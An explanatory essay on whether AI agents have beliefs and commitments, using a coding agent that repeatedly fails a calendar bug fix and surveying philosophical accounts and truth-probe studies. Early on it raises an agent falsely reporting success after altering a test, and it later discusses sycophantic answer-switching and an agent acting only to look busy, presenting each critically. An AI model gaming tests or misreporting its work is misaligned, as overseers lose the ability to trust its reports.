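# Belief, commitment and persistence through failure in AI systems

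## The question and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as text for its next step. People now give agents jobs that last for hours, such as repairing software or analysing data, and some attempts fail along the way. Whether a person in the same position keeps going depends partly on what she believes about her chances and partly on how firmly she has decided to do the job. Whether an AI agent has beliefs and commitments in anything like this sense is a question in the philosophy of mind and action, and also an empirical question about how these systems behave and what happens inside them.

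Suppose a calendar program puts some users' meetings on the wrong day. Its owner asks a coding agent (an agent whose tools let it read and write files and run programs) to fix it, and supplies a set of automatic tests, one of which fails. The agent rewrites the function that converts times between time zones, then runs the tests, and the same test fails. It rewrites the function in two other ways, and the test still fails.

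The agent can now edit the same function a fourth time, change method and look for the fault in the database where the program stores its dates, or tell the owner that it has not managed the repair. It can also falsely claim that the program works, perhaps after altering the test so that it passes. Retrying, changing method and reporting failure can each be sensible, depending on what the three failures revealed and how much time and resources another attempt would take, but making the false claim can't be.

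### What a language model is and what an agent adds

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how developers set those weights. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts them over text and code, often trillions of words, so that the network gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Posttraining adjusts them further, using example conversations and human rankings of answers, so that the model follows instructions and keeps to norms such as helpfulness and honesty. To write, the model computes a probability for each possible next token; the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Millière and Buckner warn against concluding from this that a model only predicts tokens.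 The training objective explains how the weights got their values, but not what the trained network computes with them.

Tool calling turns such a model into an agent. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) explains the process for readers outside computer science. The model writes text in a prescribed format that names a tool, such as a command that runs the tests. A separate program, called the harness, executes the command, appends the output to the text and returns it all to the model. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses "harness" for all code and configuration other than the model, so that an agent is a model plus a harness.

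In the calendar case, the harness first assembles the standing instructions, the owner's request, descriptions of the tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model's output then either calls a tool or delivers a final answer. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a loop of this kind, which also checks after each tool result whether the text has grown past a limit, and which stops when the model delivers an answer instead of calling a tool. A false report of success therefore ends the run the same way a true one does, unless another part of the harness intervenes. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) describes one such part, a verifier, which checks whether the agent accomplished the task "rather than accepting the model's word", but lists it as optional.

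### What carries over between steps

By the time the agent makes a fourth attempt, only a few things can connect it with the first three.

The model's weights do not change while it is in use. They hold its general habits, including any habit of trying again, and whatever it learned in training about time zones. So they can't record that this particular repair failed this afternoon.

That news is in the context window, the text a model can read at one time, which includes its own earlier output. Natangelo (2025), in *The Narrative Continuity Test*, stresses that nothing persists from one call of the model to the next, so each call must include the whole conversation again, and anything that no longer fits is lost, however important it is. Natangelo infers that scaling up such systems will never let them sustain a goal over time. This conclusion about architecture doesn't follow from the mechanics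 alone, because text that the harness resends at every step can carry a lot of information from one call to the next.

A language model carries forward more than the words of its text. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how this happens in a transformer, the dominant design for language models. For each token, the model computes and stores lists of numbers that encode what it has extracted so far, and at each later token its attention mechanism retrieves the relevant ones. In Llama 3 70B, which the paper estimates is at most a twentieth the size of frontier systems, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to earlier tokens (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, times 100 earlier positions), and each link carries 128 numbers. The model computes all of these numbers from its weights and the text, so if the harness cuts the passage about the second repair,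 the model loses whatever it had worked out from that passage when it next processes the shortened text.

The harness can also keep text outside the window. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains why this is needed in a post quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem*: each new working session "begins with no memory of what came before". Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a directory of files that the model can write in one session and read in another. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a session log, a complete record of events from which a fresh copy of the harness can resume after a crash. The half-repaired program also stays on the disk. None of this affects the model until the harness puts it back into the context, which is why Gunsilius and colleagues treat stored notes as part of the input to a run rather than as the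 model's memory.

Harnesses often shorten a long context by replacing it with a summary, which loses detail. Anthropic concedes that it is hard to know in advance which details later steps will need. Suppose the summary records that the second repair failed but not why, and the agent then makes much the same edit again. An observer would call that stubborn, but the agent repeated the edit because it no longer had the reason for the failure.

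### What might do the believing

In the calendar case, "the agent" in "The agent believes the fourth edit will work" could refer to several things. It could mean the model, which is the architecture and its fixed weights, or the instance, which is one run of that model on a particular context. It could also mean the character, which is the helpful assistant in whose voice the text is written, or the whole agent system, including its harness and notes.

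The model seems a poor candidate for having beliefs about this repair. Beckmann and Butlin report three objections from the philosopher David Chalmers: a model is an abstract object, it does not change during a conversation as an instance does, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it. The hardware is not a much better candidate, because a data centre may spread one conversation over several machines and run many conversations on a single one. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers attributes "quasi-beliefs" to "quasi-agents", virtual entities that belong to a thread of conversation and its memory. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the instance because attention links its steps so richly. They also find two other views hard to dismiss, both of which make the character part of what defines the individual.

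Other views differ more widely. Jonathan Birch, to whom Beckmann and Butlin respond, thinks there is too little psychological connection between one step of computation and the next for any lasting subject to exist, and he calls the apparent subject an illusion. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) instead argues that the character has mental states, which consist in patterns that arise between the user and the model and are recorded in the conversation. On this account, the character can therefore persist even when several models take turns producing it.

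The dispute matters in practice because some harnesses switch to a different model after repeated failures. If that happens after the third repair in the calendar case, the new instance reads a record of three failures that were not its own. If beliefs and commitments belong to instances, then nothing has persisted through failure, and a new instance has taken over the job. If they belong to the thread, the character or the whole system, the same thing failed three times and is continuing. When a single model does the entire job within a single context, these candidates largely coincide and the choice matters less. Belief and commitment also need not have the same owner. Knowledge of how time zones work might belong to the model, while a task list in a file, which outlasts every instance, keeps the job going.

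### Belief, credence, goal, intention, commitment

The remaining terms come from ordinary talk about people, and the example used here is a learner driver who has failed her test twice. A *belief* is a state that represents something as true and guides what its holder says and does. The learner believes that the test route includes a hill start, so she tells her instructor that it does and practises hill starts. A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Her credence that she will pass next time might be 0.6.

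Her *goal* is what she is trying to achieve, which is to get a driving licence. An *intention* is something she has settled on doing, such as sitting the test on Friday. The intention is a *commitment* when she doesn't readily reconsider it and it constrains her later choices. For example, she doesn't rethink taking the test after every bad lesson, and she turns down a trip that falls on the Friday.

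A third failed test is evidence about her driving, so her credence should fall, perhaps from 0.6 to 0.4. Her commitment might not change, since a licence can be worth another attempt at either credence. Philosophers disagree about what a state must do to count as a belief, and about what a commitment adds to a strong desire. Language models raise a further difficulty, because a model may write "I am confident that this edit will fix it" as a likely continuation of a programmer's message, whether or not anything in the system corresponds to the confidence.

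### Repetition and persistence

Many machines keep trying without believing or committing to anything. An email program that can't reach its server tries again a minute later, and again after that. Harnesses contain similar code. *What makes a harness a harness* includes retry logic, which re-runs steps that failed for temporary reasons. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* mentions "continuation patterns such as the Ralph Loop", in which a script restarts the agent on the same instructions each time it stops.

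A fourth attempt by a script set to make ten attempts may look identical to a fourth attempt by a determined engineer. The difference shows when the reasons for trying again change, because the script makes its fourth attempt regardless, while an agent whose persistence responds to reasons adjusts. If the third failure produces an error message showing that the dates are already wrong when they leave the database, so that no edit to the time-zone function can help, the agent turns to the database. If the third edit fixed the fault for every user outside one country, the agent keeps working on the function. If the owner writes that she is scrapping the program, the agent stops.

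Such responsiveness comes in degrees (an agent might react to a new error message but ignore the mounting bill), and definitions of agency often require some of it. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) require an agent to use feedback from the world to adapt what it does. The philosopher Patrick Butlin, as Millière and Buckner summarise him, requires an agent to be sensitive to the instrumental value of its outputs, meaning how well they serve a goal over several steps. Natangelo defines goal persistence as keeping an objective through distractions until it is completed, is revised or expires, and making any revision explicit.

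A single system can contain both kinds of retrying. In the service that Anthropic describes, Claude's code runs in a container, a sealed-off computing environment. If the container dies, the harness passes the failure to Claude as an error message, and Claude may retry or do something else. If the harness itself crashes, ordinary code restarts it from the log without a decision by Claude. The engineers may have excellent reasons for the automatic restart, but the code will keep restarting the harness after those reasons no longer apply. One can therefore infer little about an agent's persistence from the number of attempts without knowing which part of the system produced them.

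### Four questions

The question of whether an agent persists through failure the way a person can combines several questions. Does the system have beliefs, such as that the fault is in the time-zone function, or does it only produce sentences that would express that belief if a person wrote them? If it has beliefs, are they stable, so that it changes its view of the fault in response to test results but not merely because the owner sounds doubtful? Does it have commitments, so that its decision to repair the program continues to guide its choices after a failure, or does it choose each step afresh based on the latest text?

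The last question is whether belief and commitment together explain what the agent does after the third failure better than a retry rule or a habit from training does. An agent could have both and still act for another reason. For example, it might think the fourth edit is unlikely to work and make it anyway because the harness allows no other action.

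## What it would take for a language model to have beliefs

After its first failed repair, the coding agent in the calendar case writes that the fault lies in the time-zone function. Two philosophers could agree on every fact about the agent and still disagree about whether it believes this, because they disagree about which of those facts make up a belief. Representationalists look for a state inside the model. Dispositionalists look at how the agent tends to act and react across many situations, and interpretationists ask whether beliefs and desires best explain what it does.

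### A state inside the model

A representationalist holds that the agent believes the fault is in the function only if it has an internal state that represents the fault as being there and plays the right part in producing its inferences and actions. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for such states in a model's activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it processes a text. They take five conditions from rival theories of mental representation and argue that language models meet each one. The state must carry information about the world, as smoke carries information about fire. It must help to cause what the system does, and it must take part in something like ordinary reasoning. Its structure must mirror the structure of what it represents, and a selective process such as evolution must have given it the function of representing that thing.

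Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. Li and colleagues then trained probes (small classifiers that read a property from a model's activations) to tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. The activations therefore carry information about the board, but that information might be only the list of moves, and a probe that had learned the rules in its own training could work out the board from that list. To rule this out, the researchers edited the activations to change the apparent state of a square, and the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. The model also played just as well in games that began with an opening move missing from its training data, which memorisation can't explain.

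The evidence for the other conditions comes from different models. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, a text-only model, examples that matched words for reds to numerical colour codes. It could then match words for blues to their codes, which suggests that its colour concepts are related to one another in roughly the way that colours are. Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from a process with hidden states, and found that the activations systematically represented how probable each hidden state was, given the sequence so far. Goldstein and Levinstein call these probabilities the transformer's credences. Training also involves selection, because it keeps the changes to the weights that reduce prediction error. Unlike evolution, it does not work on random variation, but Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why that should affect whether a state has a function.

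Goldstein and Levinstein also report contrary results. Lin and colleagues suggest that Othello-GPT picks its moves with thousands of one-off rules, which looks less like reasoning from a picture of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein also accept that even a Roomba vacuum cleaner may partly meet some of the five conditions, so their argument depends on language models meeting them to a much higher degree.

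Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that this kind of search can identify beliefs. What a probe finds depends on the concepts the researcher brings to it. In the Othello work, sorting squares into "black" and "white" gives very different results from sorting them by whose turn it is. They also point out that people can accept a claim without believing it, as a barrister may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptances shift with the practical stakes. The coding agent might treat "the fault is in the time-zone function" as a working assumption only because that function is easy to edit. To find out, a researcher would have to vary the evidence and how easy the function is to edit, each separately, and watch what the agent does.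 A probe that picks out true statements isn't enough on its own.

Goldstein and Levinstein don't claim that representation is enough for belief. Even on Fodor's version of representationalism, a belief has to combine with desires to guide behaviour, and they think it is unclear whether the representations in language models do this reliably.

### A pattern of dispositions

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel argues that having a belief is nothing more than having a certain pattern of dispositions to act, think and feel, regardless of the inner machinery behind it. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, for example, tends to say so when asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them and think a little less of a friend who wears them. Each tendency holds only other things being equal, since she might keep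 quiet to spare the friend's feelings. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs with personality traits. Something in an extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but being an extravert consists in being outgoing, whatever the brain is like.

To support this, Schwitzgebel imagines an alien whose internal workings are as unlike ours as possible, but who recoils from dungarees and judges their wearers just as we might. He thinks most people would say the alien believes dungarees are hideous. If we insisted on a separate word for the alien's state, we would soon need a third word for what the alien and the human share, and that third word would be the useful one. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum have called this approach unscientific because it ignores the mechanisms that cognitive science studies. Schwitzgebel replies that an account built on human mechanisms would rule out belief in an AI system just because its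 architecture differs from ours.

Some of the dispositions in his pattern are dispositions to have conscious experiences, and nobody knows how to check whether a language model has any. He therefore defines a substitute, belief\*, which leaves experience out. A model believes\* that P if:

- it consistently says P, or something equivalent, when someone asks about P directly;
- it often says P when P bears on something else it is writing;
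- it rarely denies P, denies what plainly follows from P, or claims not to know;
- it commonly draws the obvious conclusions from P when they matter to what it is about to write;
- it keeps these dispositions fairly stable unless new evidence against P turns up.

Schwitzgebel keeps the conditions vague on purpose, since ordinary talk of belief is vague too. In March 2025 he judged that language models did not generally meet them. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, one reply named iron and gave its atomic number as 27, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and finally chose cobalt. The models of that time were stable on whether Paris is the capital of France and drew the right inferences. He expected rapid change, and newer models may well handle the periodic table better. His approach still applies to them because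 it assesses one claim at a time, so a model can believe\* that Paris is the capital of France and have no belief\* about whether waffles are better than eggs.

By this standard, one sentence in the coding agent's output is weak evidence of a belief\*. The evidence is stronger if the agent also edits the function, expects the test to pass afterwards and names the function when the owner asks what went wrong.

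### The best explanation of what a system does

Interpretationists start from how people use beliefs to explain each other's behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) describe the view as holding that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. In Goldstein and Lederman's (2025) version, a system has whatever beliefs best predict its actions on the assumption that it is rational. Daniel Dennett held that any system whose behaviour we can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, 2025).

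Interpretationism is close to dispositionalism, and *AI Wellbeing* treats the difference as mainly one of emphasis. But interpretationists rely more heavily on rationality, and they assign beliefs and desires together. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defined believing that P as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if P and one's other beliefs were true. A single action therefore fits many combinations of belief and desire. An agent that edits the time-zone function may believe that the fault is there and want to fix it, or believe that the fault is elsewhere and want to look busy. Telling these apart requires observing more of the agent's behaviour. For example, an agent that only wanted to look busy would have little reason to run the test if nobody would read the result.

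Goldstein and Levinstein are more guarded about action than about representation. One worry is that a system which only produces text hardly acts. They answer that some models already control robots (Google's PaLM-E could fetch a bag of potato chips on request) and that a human whose whole life took place in text would still have beliefs and desires. As evidence of planning, they cite experiments by Mei and colleagues with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. An earlier version of ChatGPT tended to make more generous proposals after playing the responder. This is weak evidence, since it may show only that earlier text in the context affects later text. Coding agents are better evidence. They divide a large job into parts, write code across several files, run tests and revise the plan when a test fails, and it is natural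 to explain this behavior by what they believe about the code and what they are trying to achieve.

Goldstein and Levinstein then list three complications. The agent's goals come from the user's prompt, it starts each session with no memory, and, as Raphaël Millière argues, current training methods produce shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt instead of a coherent set of values. The point about prompts seems the weakest, because an employee who takes on a repair at her manager's request can still want to finish it. The point about memory doesn't hold for agents whose harness supplies notes from earlier sessions. Millière's point is harder to answer, because if an agent's behaviour comes from many shallow tendencies, a list of them might predict it better than any set of beliefs and desires.

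They take the threat of instability most seriously. A small change in the wording of a question can change a model's answer, which makes it hard to attribute the answers to a single believer. They offer two possible replies. Each session may create a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that the agent playing chess today has no interest in the poem that another wrote yesterday. Or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the answers, in which case the model sometimes says things it doesn't believe. They commit to neither reply and leave open whether language models have the dispositions to act that belief requires.

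### Contact with the world

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan (2022) argues that a system has beliefs in the full sense only if it can tell truth from falsehood, which requires a standard outside its own words to measure them against. He imagines that Alice asks Bob which country lies to the south of Rwanda. Bob says he thinks it is Burundi, and a simple chatbot then gives her the same answer. Bob can check his answer by looking it up, asking someone who knows, or reasoning it through. A bare language model only models which words are likely to follow which, so Shanahan concludes that it has no outside standard and believes nothing. He thinks a whole chatbot is at least the kind of thing that could have beliefs, but that it has none if it can only exchange text with a user.

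Goldstein and Levinstein would dispute the word "only". They argue that representing the world can be an efficient way to predict text. Some grasp of physics, for instance, would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook. This is a good reply to the claim that prediction excludes representation, but it doesn't answer much of Shanahan's argument, because a model might contain an accurate picture of Central Africa and have no way to check it.

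In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says that his subject is when the word "belief" is appropriate, and rejects the common reading that he denied outright that any system based on a language model could have beliefs. He suggests that the word was originally used in situations like one where someone asks whether a pot is full of water, and another person walks over, looks in and acts on what she finds. A chatbot can't do this. Image input brings a system somewhat closer, retrieving web pages or running code brings it closer again, and a robot body brings it closer still. On this graded view, the coding agent is a much better candidate for having beliefs than the chatbots of 2022, because running the test is a way of going to look, and the result changes what the agent does next. For a belief about where a program goes wrong, the program's behaviour is surely the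 relevant part of the world, though a critic could insist that only contact with physical things counts.

A different objection is that nothing in a model is about anything. In the causal version, a state is about cats only if cats cause it in the right way. Text, not cats, causes a language model's states, so none of them is about cats. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats caused people to write about cats, so a long causal chain does run from cats to the model. They add that representation can't require direct causation. A barometer reading represents a coming storm although neither causes the other; a fall in air pressure causes both. Many current models also take in images, so an argument about text alone would not apply to them.

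Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrate the objection with an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. The octopus learns to imitate the islanders' messages but has never seen anything on land. Bender and Koller argue that if one islander described a catapult she had just invented, the octopus would not know how to respond. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view on what the octopus can represent, but they think a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what was producing the messages, much as scientists form hypotheses about things too small to see.

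Philosophers of language also disagree about whether a model's sentences mean anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that literal meaning requires certain intentions and that models can't plausibly have them. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends the opposite conclusion, on the grounds that the names a model uses get their reference from the intentions behind its design. This dispute doesn't settle whether models have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that someone who reads French aloud without knowing the language may mean nothing by it but still has beliefs. And the premise that models lack the right intentions is already a claim about their psychology, so it isn't a neutral starting point for arguing that they have no psychology.

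### Answering to evidence

The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that a person believes something only if she is obliged to change her mind given strong evidence against it. Nobody is obliged to do what she can't, so anyone who believes something must be able to change her mind about it. A sceptic about AI can add that a model's weights stay fixed after training, and conclude that the model has no beliefs.

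Goldstein and Levinstein answer that models do learn within a context. A model often answers better after a few examples in its prompt, and Xie and colleagues found that GPT-2 learned from such examples in much the way an ideal statistical reasoner would. But this reply applies only to beliefs that a model forms while it processes a particular text. Information in the fixed weights would still not count as belief if it can't respond to evidence. In the calendar case, the agent can give up its theory about the time-zone function during a session. If its weights also encode a general misconception about time zones, a new session will start with that misconception unless a note in the context corrects it.

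Some philosophers deny that there are any norms of belief, some accept a norm only in a trivial or purely conceptual sense, and normativists accept something stronger. Hernandez Flowerman argues more generally that if there is a norm in either sense, language models can't have beliefs, given their structure. Models do update on new information through in-context learning, but this doesn't fully answer the argument, because a thermostat also updates its reading and nobody thinks it is obliged to follow the evidence. A defender of model beliefs would need to find something that counts as success or failure for the model itself. According to the talk *Does anything matter to an LLM?*, a naturalistic theory of meaning requires at least that such success or failure be possible.

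Normativists hold that beliefs are subject to a norm of truth. In a language model, the best available candidate for the source of such a norm is the function that training gives to the model's states, since a thing with a function can fail to perform it. But pretraining selects for predicting text, and a model that correctly predicts a common error has succeeded by that standard. Later training that rewards correct answers, or code that passes its tests, comes closer to a norm of truth. A normativist can still reply that having a function is different from being under an obligation. The problem does not arise for someone who thinks there are no norms of belief.

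### Consciousness

The last objection takes both its premises from Schwitzgebel himself. The first is that believing something partly consists in dispositions to have experiences, such as surprise on finding out that one was wrong. The second, which scientific and popular opinion mostly accepts, is that AI systems are not yet conscious in any meaningful sense. If both are right, such systems are at best borderline believers. He defends the first by arguing that when we ask what a friend believes, we care about what she feels and privately thinks as well as what she does. He expects agreement on the second to break down before long, and thinks no scientific test will be able to restore it.

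Interpretationists can reject the first premise. Lederman and Mahowald stress that, on their view, very simple creatures can have beliefs, and that belief doesn't require consciousness, sentience or intelligence. Schwitzgebel's term belief\* lets the discussion continue without deciding who is right. He imagines a robot that helps nurses and has left pills in a drawer. If someone moves the pills while the robot is away, it will go to the old drawer when the pills are due, and anyone watching will say that it thinks they are still there. He predicts that people will stop using the asterisk.

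Chalmers's term "quasi-belief" serves a similar purpose to belief\*. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that philosophers must eventually decide whether a model has a quasi-belief or an actual one. That may be true if the question is what people owe to such a system. But belief\* is enough to explain why a coding agent edits the same function a fourth time, since it covers what the agent will say, infer and do.

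### Which entity has the belief

The choice of account affects which candidate (weights, instance, character, thread or whole system) could be the believer. A representationalist who locates beliefs in activations has a reason to favour the instance, as Beckmann and Butlin do, because activations belong to one run on one text. For a superficialist, the internal boundaries matter much less, and the believer is whatever displays the stable pattern, which could be the character the user talks to or the agent together with its files.

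*AI Wellbeing* discusses agents that keep a running written record, called a memory stream, and proposes that the best candidate for an agent's belief that P is a sentence in that record stating P. One such agent, built by Park and colleagues, had an initial description that gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. On this proposal, anyone who can edit the record can change what the agent believes. That goes too far as it stands, because the model may never read the sentence, or may read it and ignore it. A sentence that regularly affects what the agent does is a better candidate for a belief.

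Chalmers prefers the thread, and *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares it to a shopping cart on a retail website. Different machines may run the cart at different times, but the customer still finds her items in it, and we still consider the cart real. The comparison shows that something can persist while its hardware changes, but a shopping cart has no beliefs, so it can't show that the persisting thing is a believer. The stability that belief\* requires does favour the thread. If every call to the model involved a new believer, no belief could last from one message to the next, and it would make no sense to ask whether a model had stuck to its answer.

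### A right answer, then "are you sure?"

Suppose a user asks which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, and the model correctly answers cobalt. The user replies only "are you sure?", and the model apologises and says iron. Experiments can measure how often models abandon correct answers like this, but whether the model ever believed the answer was cobalt is a philosophical question.

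A representationalist would compare the model's internal states before and after the question. If the state that represented cobalt as the answer is still there and still guides other outputs, the model has kept its belief and said something else. If the state is gone, either the model lost the belief or the state was too fragile to count as a belief. The conversation alone doesn't show which of these happened.

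Whether the switch from cobalt to iron counts against belief\* depends on whether "are you sure?" is new evidence. It can be weak evidence of a mistake, because people tend to ask it when they suspect one. That gives the model a reason to check, and perhaps to be a little less confident in the meantime. But a check would show that manganese is number 25 and cobalt number 27, so nothing in the exchange justifies the switch to iron. A single lapse wouldn't prove that the model had no belief\*, since a pupil who knows the answer may also give in to a teacher. If the model gives in nearly every time, it has only a disposition to say "cobalt" when first asked.

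An interpretationist would compare several hypotheses. If the model believes throughout that the answer is cobalt and wants to please the user, it should go back to 27 when it writes a program that needs the right atomic number. If it treats the user's doubt as strong evidence, it should give way more readily to a chemist than to a child, and reason from iron afterwards. If it has a habit of apologising when questioned and no settled view about the element, its later uses of iron and cobalt should follow no sensible pattern.

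Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that each session contains a different agent doesn't help here, because both answers come from the same session. Their other suggestion, a stable wish to please, fits the case better. But a wish to please could explain almost any answer, so we could learn little from the answers about what the model believes. We would have to look at what it does when pleasing the user and getting things right require different actions. In the calendar case, the owner can test this by asking the coding agent whether it is sure about the time-zone function, without giving a reason, and then seeing whether it inspects the failing test again or just starts editing a different file.

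## How beliefs are measured in language models

Researchers have two ways to investigate whether a model believes a claim. They can examine the numbers the model computes while processing the claim, or they can ask it many different questions and check whether its answers are consistent with a single underlying belief. Such consistency is close to what interpretationists mean by having a belief.

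Researchers first tried to measure beliefs from a model's internals, partly because the usual ways of finding out what a person thinks seemed useless on a language model. An economist can offer someone a choice between a dollar if it rains tomorrow and a dollar if the home team wins, and learn from her choice which she thinks is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a model can't collect the dollar and may not care about money. But researchers who have a model's weights can record every activation, change any of them, and rerun the same text from the same starting point, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain.

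### How a truth probe works

A truth probe works like the probes in the Othello experiments, but it is meant to detect whether the model takes a statement to be true. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built an early one in 2023, and *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) explains the procedure.

Researchers collect thousands of statements and label each one true or false, such as "Scandium has the atomic number of 21" (true) and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat" (false). They feed each statement to the model and record the activations for its last word at one layer (a stage in the model's computation). They use the last word because the activations for each word can reflect only that word and the ones before it. In "The earth is round", only the activations for "round" can reflect the whole sentence.

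The probe takes only these activations as input, not the sentence itself. It outputs a number between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the probe, but not the model, until the number is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The simplest probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. Training a linear probe amounts to searching for a direction in the space of possible activations along which true statements lie towards one end and false ones towards the other.

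*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that sorts clear truths from clear falsehoods with 94% accuracy, using layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta. Linear probes detect truth best in the early to middle layers. In later layers, the information either disappears or takes a form they can't separate. A model that gives a wrong answer may therefore have distinguished true from false in its earlier layers and still written something else.

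### Probes that failed on the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell used 6,084 statements on six subjects. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed just by learning facts about animals or cities. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and their probes reached about 82% accuracy on scientific facts.

Levinstein and Herrmann then turned some of the test statements into negations, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true, so guessing would score roughly 50%. The probes scored between 37% and 41%. If "not" had no effect on a probe's output, its usual 82% accuracy would have fallen to about 18%, so the probes seem to have failed to register the negation much of the time. When Levinstein and Herrmann trained new probes on the original scientific facts and 550 labelled negations about companies,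 accuracy on negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%.

The other early probe, from Collin Burns and colleagues, needed no labels. It looked for a pattern in the activations consistent with the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It too gave unreliable readings when negations changed the wording. Levinstein and Herrmann think both methods have the same problem: many properties other than truth fit the training data equally well. One is "most Westerners believe it", which generally doesn't hold for both a statement and its negation.

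These 2023 results count against two probes. They don't show that LLaMA had no internal representation of truth, since a better probe might have found one.

### Four criteria for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein responded to these failures by proposing four criteria for judging whether an internal state is belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They treat each as a matter of degree.

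Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that beliefs are worth attributing to a model only if they help explain its success, and that true beliefs explain success better than false ones. They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, but nobody can say which falsehoods a system could reasonably believe after reading most of the good text on the internet. Accuracy can be tested only on settled facts, so researchers can't use it for claims about free will or the long-run effects of AI, where people would very much like to know what a model thinks. And among claims about settled facts, the true ones are nearly always the ones that are easy to verify online.

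Coherence requires the probe's readings to be consistent with each other. If the probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.1. It should give "The cup is to the right of the dog" the same probability as "The dog is to the left of the cup". The probe should also work on compound sentences. A researcher can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities for "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1.

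Uniformity requires the same representation, read in the same way, to work across subjects. A model would fail this requirement if it stored truth along a single direction but the end that meant "true" for statements about cities meant "false" for statements about arithmetic. That would count as two coding schemes.

Use requires the model to draw on the state when it produces its output. An accurate probe can fail this criterion, because activations can carry information that nothing later in the network depends on. To test for use, researchers can steer the model by changing its activations along the probe's direction while it runs, then check whether its output changes. Of the four criteria, this one matters most for an agent that has just failed. If an internal state encoded that a fourth edit was unlikely to work but didn't affect the agent's choices, it couldn't help explain why the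 agent tried the edit.

### A test of all four

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four criteria to decoder-only models, the kind behind most chatbots. They placed linear probes on the residual stream, the running set of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to, and on single attention heads, the components that fetch information from earlier tokens.

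On accuracy, the results showed that large models were strongly sensitive to truth. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' later behavior, which is evidence for use. Probes trained on varied data found directions that stayed consistent across domains, which supports uniformity. Coherence was only moderate. The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) had already found that probes on the output of attention heads consistently beat probes on whole layers, perhaps because a layer's activations mix truth with the other information the model represents.

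Mendozza and Søgaard used controlled probes, which address the worry that a probe might learn the task itself instead of reading what the model has computed. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used a similar control with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, on a multiple-choice test. A probe that combines information from many positions in the text was right 88% of the time. An identical probe trained on random labels was right 28% of the time, so most of the 88% must come from information already in the model. A linear probe reached only 32% on the same test, so a researcher who used only that probe might have concluded that the information wasn't there.

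The steering result is harder to interpret than the accuracy result. Any large enough change to a model's activations will alter its behaviour somehow, so steering is evidence about belief only if it alters behaviour in the way a change of belief would. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang, 2025) offers more specific evidence. Models sometimes retract an answer they have just given, and Yang found that they do so only when an internal signal marks the answer as wrong. Steering a model towards treating its answer as wrong made it more likely to retract the answer and to try to check it further, as one would expect of someone who had begun to doubt her answer.

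The internal signal Yang measured often disagreed with what the same model appeared to know when asked a simple factual question. So a model may be able to answer a question correctly and still treat its own wrong answer as right while writing. Similarly, a coding agent might recognise an error at once in someone else's code but carry on as though its own edit, with the same error, were sound.

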